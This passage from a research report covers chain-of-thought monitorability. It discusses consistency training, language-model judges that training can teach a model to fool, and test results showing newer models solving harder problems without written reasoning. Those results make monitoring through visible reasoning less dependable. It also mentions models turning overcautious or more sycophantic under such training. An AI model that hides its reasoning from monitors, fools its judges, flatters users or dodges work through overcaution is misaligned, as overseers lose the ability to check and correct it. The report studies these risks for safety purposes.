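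Pres and colleagues argue for this objective but don't test it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) develops a related approach, which Pres and colleagues count as another form of self-consistency.

They also discuss how training for consistency could go wrong. A model might avoid contradicting itself by giving vague or overcautious answers, so they would keep rewarding helpfulness too. The training might also reduce accuracy on tasks that need flexibility, a question they leave open. They cite an experiment in which consistency training strengthened the tendency of specially prepared models to agree with users.

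Someone also has to decide whether the reasoning explains the difference, and Pres and colleagues suggest using language models as judges. They think judging consistency is much easier than producing it. But if the judge can be fooled, training against it may produce reasoning that fools it, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval.

### Reasoning that models don't need to write

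One of the main arguments for reading chains of thought is that a model has to write down any calculation too long to do in a single forward pass. METR found good evidence for this, but the argument covers only tasks the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Models are becoming able to do more without writing it out, so the argument would weaken even if training rewards were perfect.

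The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on mathematics problems that they had to answer without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

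Suppose there are 100 tasks that would take the student 1 minute, 2 minutes and so on up to 100. With a limit of 6 minutes, the model has to write out its work on 94 of them. If the limit rises to 40 minutes, that number falls to 60, because written reasoning becomes optional on the 34 tasks that take 7 to 40 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons for the trend. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to a network's design also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects models to become harder to monitor through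 their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Constantin (2026) had already reported in September, in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, that safety researchers thought Astra reasons less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

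The 40-minute figure measures what a model can do when it has to answer at once. A model with room to write may still use its written reasoning, as many did in the tests that inserted mistakes. Mathematics problems may also suit unwritten reasoning better than other work does, and a student's time is only a rough measure of how many steps a network needs. On tasks far above the limit, a model should still leave traces of its reasoning in the text. But a developer who relies on this has to remeasure the limit for every new model, as AISI has begun to do before models are released.
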